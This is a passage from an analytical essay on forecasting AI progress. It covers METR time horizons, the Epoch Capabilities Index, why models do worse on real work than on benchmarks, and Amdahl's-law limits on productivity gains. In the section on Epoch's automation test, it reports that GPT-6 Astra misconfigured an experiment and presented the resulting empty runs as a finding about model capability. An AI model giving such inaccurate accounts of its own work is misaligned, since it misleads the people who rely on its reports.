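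It isn't even clear what such a horizon would imply about replacing an employee. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, one of the original paper's main authors asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who does the whole project alone (METR (2026)). The results couldn't be used to answer this because none of the tasks in the set at that time involved a conversation with a human, whereas most human projects that last for months are collaborations.

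A model with a 50% success rate would also need plenty of supervision. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, about a tenth of its 50% horizon. If that ratio held, a model with a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 200 hours. Where a program can check the result, users could run the model again after a failure. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, four attempts would give a 94% chance of at least one success. But GPT-5 failed every time on a third of the tasks near its horizon, and with that pattern of failures, no number of retries would raise the success rate much above two thirds.

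The scale also applies specifically to software work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. If that gap persisted, a horizon of 2,000 hours in software would correspond to 20 to 50 hours on those tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times those that OpenAI and Google find in their own work.

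### One score from many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale called the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). The index doesn't use human timings, so it is a useful check on METR's method if those timings are the method's weak point.

Averaging the scores wouldn't work, because models take different tests and developers retire the tests that have become too easy. Examiners have the same problem when pupils sit different papers, and Epoch borrows their solution, item-response theory. The method gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and assumes that the model's score on the benchmark will be about

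1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability *C* equals the benchmark's difficulty *D* should score 50%. The slope α measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and α that best reproduce all the known results.

Suppose, with invented numbers and α = 1 throughout, that an old model scores 50% on an easy test and an intermediate model scores 88%. By the formula, the intermediate model is 2 units more capable. On a hard test, the intermediate model scores 50% and a new model scores 88%, so the new model is 2 units above the intermediate model and 4 units above the old one, although the old and new models never took the same test. Overlaps like this let the index cover years in which benchmarks were introduced and retired. The zero point and the size of a unit are conventions, as with degrees Celsius.

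In autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch also computes the index from mathematics or software benchmarks alone. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software by 164 to 167. Its two-point lead on the general index therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks and is weak evidence that Astra is more capable overall.

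The index has also shown acceleration. In its autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), according to a summary by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI). The estimate covers one company, but it doesn't depend on how long anyone took to do a task, so it gives some independent support to the recent steepening of METR's chart.

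However, both measures share a weakness. They mostly cover work that a program can mark, because such tests are much cheaper to run. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that even the top two models on the ECI fell short of the standard Epoch sets for its own employees.

### Few long tasks, roughly timed

The January revision had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had human timings for only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. The November update has the same problem, since most of the human times for its longer tasks are also estimates.

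These times are rough even when measured. METR's March analysis found that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are likely to be ones whose lengths METR overestimated, because an overestimate moves a task up the list. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, although METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

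A few tasks can also change a result substantially. On METR's private tasks alone, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from RE-Bench, a public set of five machine-learning research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine. Opus 4.6 is generally good at this kind of optimisation task.

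An error that multiplies every task length by the same amount moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. If the true horizon today is 4 hours rather than 40, the forecasts for 2,000 hours slip by 3.3 doublings, or 12 months at the recent pace. That is a large delay for a 20-month forecast, but it doesn't refute the trend.

An error that affects only the long tasks is more troublesome. Suppose the horizon appears to have gone from 5 hours to 40 in a year, which is three doublings, one every four months. If the long tasks really take half as long as METR believes, the horizon reached only 20 hours, and each doubling took six months. The same error would hardly affect the long-run trend. Since GPT-2 the horizon has grown by a factor of thousands, more than a dozen doublings, and removing one of them changes the average doubling time by less than a tenth. METR has answered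 its critics along these lines. Its January note treats the long-run slope as the important result and warns against caring about the exact horizon of any one model. But it also passes on a colleague's concern that wrong estimates for long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The seven-month figure is therefore more reliable than the 3.6-month figure, which matters more for forecasts but depends on the least certain timings.

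METR's choice of workers could also affect both the length of the measured horizons and how fast they appear to grow. Top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's contractors, so every horizon would be shorter if measured against them. METR also leaves out failed attempts, arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But if someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than that.

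*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried these uncertainties through the whole calculation. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger workers, who would have finished them sooner than the others, but this could not be tested for lack of data. If it did, the long tasks are longer than their measured times suggest, and the true trend is steeper than the published one.

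People also fail long tasks, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as METR's human participants. That length has doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. If the faster trend continued, models would match people at every task length in about 2026 or 2027.

Much of this extra speed probably comes from the different slopes of the two success curves. Suppose people have a 50% horizon of four hours, and their success rate falls half as steeply with task length as the model's (β = 0.5 against 1). As the model's 50% horizon doubles from one hour to two and then to four, the point where the curves cross quadruples from 15 minutes to one hour and then to four hours. It is reasonable to want a comparison with people, but this one depends on the human failures that METR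 considers uninformative.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for the same trend elsewhere by applying the method to benchmarks in areas such as scientific questions, computer use and self-driving, and found noisier but similar growth. A critic of METR's chart, replying to readers of the newsletter Transformer, objects that these are not independent confirmations, because annotators guessed many of the task times, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train hard for all of the benchmarks. The critic seems right about the quality of the evidence, but it is less clear that such shared errors would produce the same steady growth in every area.

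### Which curve?

METR fits one curve to each model's successes and failures and another to the whole series of models. A few failures on easy tasks can distort the first curve. Ignoring Opus 4.6's few failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes improves its record but lowers its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. This happens because a logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few failures there flatten it, and a flatter curve predicts more success on very long tasks. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. These changes are smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

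The curve through the whole series matters more for step 4. METR uses an exponential, which fits the models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Critics often reply that real-world growth tends to follow a logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off. METR answers that it has seen no slowdown, and that when a logistic curve is fitted only to its early part, tiny changes in the data produce very different ceilings.

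That is a good reason not to publish a logistic forecast, but it is little evidence about whether a ceiling exists. In logistic growth with a ceiling *L*, the proportional growth rate at a horizon *H* is (1 − *H*/*L*) times the original rate. Suppose the ceiling were 2,000 hours, about one working year, though there is no particular reason to put it there. Growth at 40 hours would be only 2% slower than at the start, too small a difference to detect in data this noisy. At 1,000 hours it would be half as fast. Unbroken exponential growth up to now is therefore equally compatible with a horizon that never reaches a working year and one that goes far past it.

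The trend could also bend upwards. METR's January note acknowledges a good argument for this. An AGI could presumably do tasks of any length that people can, so its horizon would be infinite, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches 2,000 hours, about a working year, in 16 months and becomes infinite in 36. If each doubling takes 10% longer instead, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours only 10 months later, at 26 months, but is still only about 6,000 hours after 36.

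In a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, changing the assumption about how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last can move the predicted date of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. Past data can't settle which assumption is right. According to *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable statistical models fit METR's January data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

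### Are the units equal?

Repeated doublings of the time horizon show steady growth only if each doubling represents the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AIs by estimating from the data how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time it takes a human. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises at all. A model that can do 3-minute tasks can nearly do 30-minute ones, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a factor of ten, takes much more improvement.

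An easy stretch of the scale doesn't seem to explain the faster growth since 2023. The best models crossed that stretch between GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour in February 2025, which is 4.1 doublings in 23 months, or one every 5.6 months. From there to about 40 hours in November 2026 is another 5.3 doublings in 21 months, or one every four months. The measurements for the two periods use different sets of tasks, so the comparison is loose, but progress seems to have sped up on the part of the scale where each doubling is harder.

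Human time can also fail to measure how hard a task is for a model. OpenAI found that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not correlate with a model's chance of success, although price should roughly track the hours involved. METR's January note still has no explanation for this.

Gregory Lewis makes the more general argument that no scale of capability has equal units, as a ruler does. The step from 150 to 160 on the ECI may not be the same size as the step from 140 to 150. Someone could stretch the top half of the index, adjust the formula to match, and get the same ranking of models and the same fit to the data. Likewise, replacing each time horizon with its logarithm turns exponential growth into steady growth, so whether capability is growing exponentially depends partly on which scale one prefers. The same objection applies to the finding that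 Anthropic's models have advanced twice as fast since October 2025, because that finding depends on a point gained at the top of the ECI being equal to a point gained lower down.

The argument does not weaken step 2. Stretching a scale never changes the order of the models on it, and the models of 2026 succeed at tasks on which those of 2023 failed every time. The argument also doesn't affect forecasts about particular tasks, because whether they come true doesn't depend on the choice of units. One such forecast is that by mid-2028 a model will have a 50% chance of completing software projects that take a newcomer a year.

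Claims that models are becoming "ten times more capable" every year have weaker support, and so does the step from a straight line to superintelligence. A line that is straight on one scale bends on another, and both scales fit the past equally well. METR's author calls speculation about horizons of months or years fraught. The choice of scale makes little difference over the next doubling or two, and the record of 2026 favours extrapolation. But superintelligence might need many doublings, and the chart alone can't support step 4 over that range, so the case has to rest on what is driving the growth.

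## Why models do worse on real work than on tests

On METR's tests, the best models can finish software tasks that take a person about a week, but in actual jobs they still fail at much shorter ones. Dates projected from test results may therefore be too early. How much too early depends on what causes the gap between tests and real work, and whether it is growing. The gap doesn't refute step 2 of the inference, because newer models also beat older ones at real work.

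### What a test leaves out

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three benchmarks of paid work outside programming. OpenAI's GDPval has tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment. APEX-Agents covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects, mostly multimedia work such as 3D models and animations. In all three, a model receives one fixed set of instructions and returns one set of files. An employee would normally ask questions along the way, get comments on a draft, and know something about the company's policies and plans.

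GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply only the files the job needs, while APEX-Agents mixes them with unrelated ones. In February 2026 the best model matched or beat professionals on 74% of GDPval's tasks, and the top score on APEX-Agents was 30%. Unrelated files can't fully explain the gap between tests, because the Remote Labor Index has none and its top score was 4%. Its projects took freelancers 29 hours on average and require visual work, which models handle less well than text.

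At work, the person asking often doesn't know what to ask. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, includes a homeowner called Anna who wants to know whether to sell her condo in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly worked out that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But the break requires her to have lived there for two of the five years before the sale, and she moved out in August 2024. If the sale slipped past the end of August 2027 she would lose the break, and the agent never mentioned it. A test that scored only the answer to Anna's question would have given full marks. (Surge sells training data to AI companies, so it has a commercial reason to look for such failures.)

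Real work also involves other people and their rules. ORGWorld, a benchmark of simulated nine-hour workdays, gives agents responsibilities that change during the day and organisational rules to follow. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Thirteen of the other 16 models completed fewer than 20%. Models with similar scores on ordinary benchmarks can evidently score very differently on this one.

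Automatic scoring also hides part of the gap between test results and real work. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the automatic tests for 38% of a set of programming issues. METR also checked whether the work had adequate tests and documentation and whether other programmers could read and maintain it. It concluded that the automatic scores overestimated the model's ability.

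Using an AI as the judge doesn't solve this. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace the human judges of the Remote Labor Index with an agent that opens each piece of work and inspects it as a client would. The developers tuned the agent until it agreed with the human judges about four older models, but it then accepted far too many projects from two newer ones: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, where human judges accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where they accepted 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch that, and current agents are bad at operating such software. The automatic judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could track relative progress.

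### Why small error rates matter

A client can reject a whole job over one mistake. In HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, Sehwag, a researcher on the Remote Labor Index, gives the example of a window with a beautiful design but the wrong dimensions. She says agents complete parts of tasks but can't reliably finish whole tasks.

Suppose a job has *n* steps, all of which have to go right, and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of finishing the whole job correctly is

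*pⁿ*

If an agent has a probability *p* = 0.95 of getting each step right, and errors are independent, it completes a 20-step job without error 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Raising *p* to 0.99 increases that to 82%. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% might look minor on a test of single steps, but it more than doubles the share of 20-step jobs the agent completes.

A model can do most parts of a task correctly and still rarely complete the whole task. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long projects with thousands of emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the scoring criteria than any other model. It met all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. A model that independently met each of 15 criteria with probability 0.8 would meet all 15 about 3.5% of the time.

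Assuming independent errors is too pessimistic for an agent that can notice its mistakes. Suppose it notices a fraction *c* of them and retries those steps once, with the same chance of success, *p*, as on the first try. Each step then succeeds with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*cp*. If *p* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.8, this probability is 0.988, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 79%, nearly as much as if the agent made a fifth as many errors.

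METR's results also count against the simple formula. If an agent made errors at a constant rate per hour of human work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, so its 50% horizon should have been three or four hours, but METR measured 12. The agent may have been recovering from errors, or some long tasks may have suited it. Either would widen the gap between the two horizons.

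Error correction depends on the agent noticing the error, and agents tend to overrate their own work. The Center for AI Safety got better results by adding a second agent as a critic, which inspects the work and sends it back until it approves it or the budget runs out. Human colleagues check work in the same way in most jobs, but tests that forbid help remove that check.

### Epoch's attempt to automate itself

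Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work several times in 2026. In February, its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his tasks over to models, which failed all of them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* compares judging automation from benchmarks to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is good there, when the keys may be somewhere else.

In the more systematic October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got roughly the background a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

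*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% when Epoch scored their results against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. The 65% average doesn't mean that AI could do 65% of the work, since the requirements it met may have been the easier ones. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these results if an employee had submitted them.

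Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It didn't notice the mistake and reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Even if every later step was competent, the mistake made the conclusion worthless. In a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment.

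In November Epoch tested six models again, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. As Hong reports, none met the standard for employees.

The test covers a handful of tasks at one research organisation, so its results are weak evidence about the average office. It also understates progress. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch partly automated that step in its daily work and removed it from the test. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that models master, models will always look inadequate on those that remain.

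### Half of the short research tasks

OpenAI can observe something closer to ordinary work, because its researchers use coding agents all day. It published results on 18 November in *Research acceleration* (2026). In October, agents finished an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human intervention, up from 23% in March. The estimated rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

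OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 6 September, an earlier report with the same main title, explains the basic method, which OpenAI updated for November. An AI classifier examined the agents' sessions and judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long each would take a person, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. This exclusion probably tilts the sample towards work whose results are easy to check. The classifier might also overrate newer models, as the automatic judge of freelance projects did, although looking for evidence that code worked is easier than inspecting a 3D model.

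Changes in what researchers delegate could have a larger effect. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and the share of monitoring rose from 10% to 40%, overall success would rise from 30% to 47% even if the agents did not improve. Comparing tasks of similar length reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because three hours of monitoring is a very different job from three hours of difficult programming.

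The bias can also go the other way. In September OpenAI found that researchers were giving agents longer and higher-level tasks than before, which would make the agents' improvement look smaller than it was. OpenAI warns that the November figures don't isolate changes in capability.

The requirement that agents work "without human intervention" is also demanding. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. An agent that needs one correction halfway through a six-hour task counts as a failure in the November figures, even though it may have saved most of the six hours. Some researchers presumably also stepped in when the agent would have recovered by itself.

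The researchers complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI sampled some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers credited humans with them, but they said that OpenAI's agent Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. Respondents didn't have to make this trade, but researchers clearly find the agents useful even though they fail at half of the shorter tasks.

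Their complaint about judgment matches the results of another test. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers and thousands of dollars of computing credit to answer them. It points out that most other tests of AI research use narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

### Naam's comparison

Naam uses such internal figures to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong. He uses data from OpenAI and from Google's published description of its Gemini 4 Argon model to estimate the length of task that agents inside each company complete with 80% reliability. He then converts the same models' ECI scores into METR time horizons. These benchmark-based predictions are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress by the AI Futures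 Project, overshoots by a factor of more than 110.

He also gives larger ratios for the best model available on 1 September. Its predicted 80% horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the internal horizon at OpenAI and 177 times the one at Google. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The table gives the results of fitting METR's curve to each month's two rates, with every task assigned the middle length of its band on a logarithmic scale (2.8 or 5.7 hours).

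| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Given the data, Naam's figure of 12 minutes is about right for OpenAI, but his figure of 26.7 hours is much harder to accept. METR's November results suggest a 50% horizon of about 40 hours for the best models. If the 80% horizon for these models is about a tenth as long, as it was for Opus 4.6, it would be around 4 hours. Using 4 hours instead of 26.7 reduces the gap from a factor of 133 to a factor of 15 to 20.

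This is relevant to the first of Naam's three objections, that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. The conversion seems to inflate his largest ratios, but a 15-fold gap is still very large.

The second objection is that Anthropic, which has published less detailed data, may be far ahead of the other two companies. Some evidence supports this. Fable 5.2 had the best result on ORGWorld, and human judges of the Remote Labor Index accepted more than twice as many projects from Fable 5 as from GPT-5.5, although Fable 5 had three times the budget per project. But on Epoch's tasks in October, Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models tied. METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, but as The Rundown AI notes, that finding comes from benchmarks of clearly defined tasks. It can't settle the question because this is the kind of evidence in dispute. Naam wants Anthropic to publish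 figures like OpenAI's, which would settle it.

The third objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask for an analysis of data that turn out not to exist, whereas benchmarks normally exclude such tasks. If one task in five were impossible, an agent could succeed at most 80% of the time, and failing even a few of the possible tasks would put it below 80%, however short the tasks were. Removing that many tasks from OpenAI's October figures raises the success rates to about 58% and 44%, and the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44 minutes. METR's 4 hours is still between five and six times as long. One in five is a guess, and the true share is probably lower.

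Naam's claim that the gap is growing depends heavily on using the 80% horizon. In the table, that horizon grew by only about 30% in seven months, while METR's trend would have multiplied it by 3.9. But October's 80% horizon of 16 minutes is far below the two-to-eight-hour tasks it was calculated from, so small errors in the data can change it a lot. If the October rates had been 47% and 34% instead of 46% and 35%, the implied horizon would be 25 minutes, nearly double the March figure.

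The 50% horizon is much less sensitive, because agents' success on the shorter tasks is already close to 50%. It grew 2.6-fold over the same seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months but faster than its long-run doubling time of seven months.

### Delay, slower trend or measurement?

The first possibility is that performance on real work trails performance on tests. On METR's tests, the best models had a 50% horizon of about one hour in February 2025 and two hours that April. OpenAI's agents reached roughly those levels on delegated research in March and October 2026, 13 and 18 months later. If the delay stayed at 18 months and models could complete year-long software projects half the time on METR's tests in mid-2028, they would do so at work around the end of 2029. Forecasts of superintelligence would move back by about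 as much, which matters for planning but gives little support to the view that it will never arrive.

A slower trend would matter more, because the delay would keep growing. If the horizon at work started from 2.2 hours and doubled every five months, it would reach a working year in late 2030. The increase in the delay from 13 to 18 months suggests a slower trend, but METR's estimates for early 2025 are too uncertain for a five-month difference to be strong evidence. The trend would also appear slower if researchers delegated harder work as agents improved.

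Differences in measurement could account for a large part of the gap. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled newcomer. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who know the company's code, they would be shorter for the same task. Suppose newcomers need three times as long. OpenAI's 50% horizon of 2.2 hours would then be 6.7 hours on METR's scale, or over 12 hours if one task in five was also impossible. With both adjustments, METR's 40 hours would be about 3 times OpenAI's figure instead of 18 times, a difference of six months at the recent pace of progress. If measurement explained the whole gap, the dates read off METR's chart would still hold.

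Converting results into hours probably doesn't explain the whole gap between tests and real work, because Epoch's staff and the judges of freelance work found serious faults without converting anything. Models' performance on real work most likely does lag their performance on tests, but by six months to a year and a half, much less than a ratio of 133 suggests. There is weak evidence that the lag is growing.

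Even this estimate covers only research and software. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models' success doesn't fall as projects get longer for humans. Models still can't transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they finish in minutes some programming and digital art projects that would take a person hours. Work like this therefore has no meaningful time horizon to extrapolate. The share of projects that human judges accepted is a better guide. For the best model, it rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year, partly because the newer models had better tools and more time.

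## Why faster tasks add less to total output

A programmer who writes code ten times as fast with an agent still doesn't finish projects ten times as fast, because meetings, reviews and decisions take as long as before. Tasks that don't speed up limit the output of companies and whole economies in a similar way. This weakens Bouchard's argument that truly capable LLMs would already have raised productivity.

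### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

Suppose a report takes ten hours to produce, three of which go on drafting. A tool that halves the drafting time saves 1.5 hours, so the speed-up on the whole report is 10/8.5, or 1.18. The general rule is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only those parts of a program that several processors can share. If *p* is the share of the original time that the tool affects and *s* is the speed-up on that share,

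total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

In the report example, *p* = 0.3 and *s* = 2. If *s* = 10, total output is 5.3 times the original when *p* = 0.9 and 10 times when *p* = 1, so speeding up the last tenth of the work nearly doubles the total.

| Share of the work affected | Total if that part is 10 times as fast | Total if that part is 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.42 |
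| 50% | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

When a tool speeds up half the work, making it 100 times faster at that half instead of 10 raises the overall speed-up only from 1.82 to 1.98. That improvement would be hard to notice from total output alone. It is also impossible to tell a modest tool from an extraordinary one this way, because doubling the speed of 30% of the work and doing 15% of it instantly both give an overall speed-up of about 1.18.

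A small gain today is therefore weak evidence about how far away full automation is, but this doesn't mean a large gain is coming. If a tenth of the work must always be done by a person at the old speed, total output can never exceed 10 times its original level, however good the tool becomes.

### Forty-five times the code

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before a planned sale of shares to the public, reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and that engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The 90% can't be used as *p* in Amdahl's law, which is a share of working time rather than of code. Headlines such as LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) therefore don't show that AI now does nine tenths of the work. If engineers used to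 spend half their time writing code and Claude now wrote all of it instantly, they would work twice as fast.

The percentage also depends on which code one counts. Redwood Research's earlier analysis, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the code that Anthropic merged into its projects, but probably closer to 90% of all useful code, including scripts run once and thrown away.

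The 45-fold figure is even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold rise that the company reported for the second quarter was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Unless Anthropic changed how it counts, code per engineer then rose more than fivefold in about three months, and output is unlikely to have risen as much. The company's very fast growth slowed in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025, which is also far less than a 45-fold increase, although progress depends on computing power as well as on engineers.

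Lines of code measure effort more than results, and in METR's first trial they went up while the work slowed down. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes are useful, but Anthropic lists them among the work that would not have happened without AI, so they didn't save anyone four years of work.

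In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much AI had raised their output. The median answer was about fourfold, though the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. If AI did its share of the work instantly, a fourfold total speed-up would mean it was doing work that had filled three quarters of their time.

The remaining work is mostly choosing what to do and checking what Claude has done. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. The company has started to automate review too. A Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change, and in a retrospective test it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Automating this kind of work raises *p*, so it could eventually matter more than writing code even faster.

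### One formula, two very different answers

Economists use a close relative of Amdahl's law to estimate what AI will add to a whole economy. The best-known estimate is by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who in 2024 multiplied four numbers:

- the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI could affect (20%)
- the share of those tasks that would be profitable to automate (23%)
- the average saving in labour costs on them (27%)
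- the share of labour in the cost of such tasks (53.5%)

The product is 0.0066, so AI would raise total factor productivity (the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital) by 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year.

The same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put 60%, 50%, 40% and 57% into the same formula and got 6.8%, ten times as much. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two calculations. No input differs by more than a factor of three, but all four of Aghion and Bunel's are higher, and the differences multiply (3 × 2.2 × 1.5 × 1.07 ≈ 10).

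The formula assumes a given level of AI ability. Its first three inputs depend on what AI can do and what it costs, so anyone who expects better models can raise them. Acemoglu's low result therefore follows from his assumptions about what AI can do, and citing it as evidence that AI will stay limited would be circular.

The formula also underestimates the gain when automation is nearly complete. Its product, *x*, is the share of total costs that AI saves. Amdahl's law gives a total of 1/(1 − *x*), while the economists' formula gives 1 + *x*. The two hardly differ when savings are small, as in the report example, where *x* is 0.15 and they give 1.18 and 1.15. If AI makes 90% of the work ten times as fast, *x* is 0.81 and the totals are 5.3 and 1.81. Multiplying shares therefore gives a reasonable estimate of what a limited AI would add, but misses most of the gain from a system that could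 do almost everything.

Amdahl's law assumes that people always want tasks in the same proportions, which is questionable because in practice they buy more of whatever gets cheaper. Suppose half of an economy's inputs became free. Under Amdahl's law, output would double. If people could substitute moderately well between tasks (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5) and everyone freed from the automated half moved to the other half, output would quadruple. But the blog Conversable Economist (2026) relays an illustrative calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, again half of all inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. That figure fits a model in which tasks are very poor substitutes and the displaced workers add nothing elsewhere. AI's assumed ability is the same in all three cases, so the results differ only because of assumptions about the rest of the economy.

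### What the official statistics show

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Quarterly figures are volatile, and the rate was 2.1% the quarter before. Growth over the whole year was 2.4%, slightly above the 2.2% average since 1947. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle.

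Erik Brynjolfsson, who worked on the customer-support study, thinks AI's effect is already visible in national productivity figures. He estimated that American productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, and called this the AI "take-off" (Fortune, 2026). The economy had grown at a healthy rate while adding only 181,000 jobs, so each worker must have produced more.

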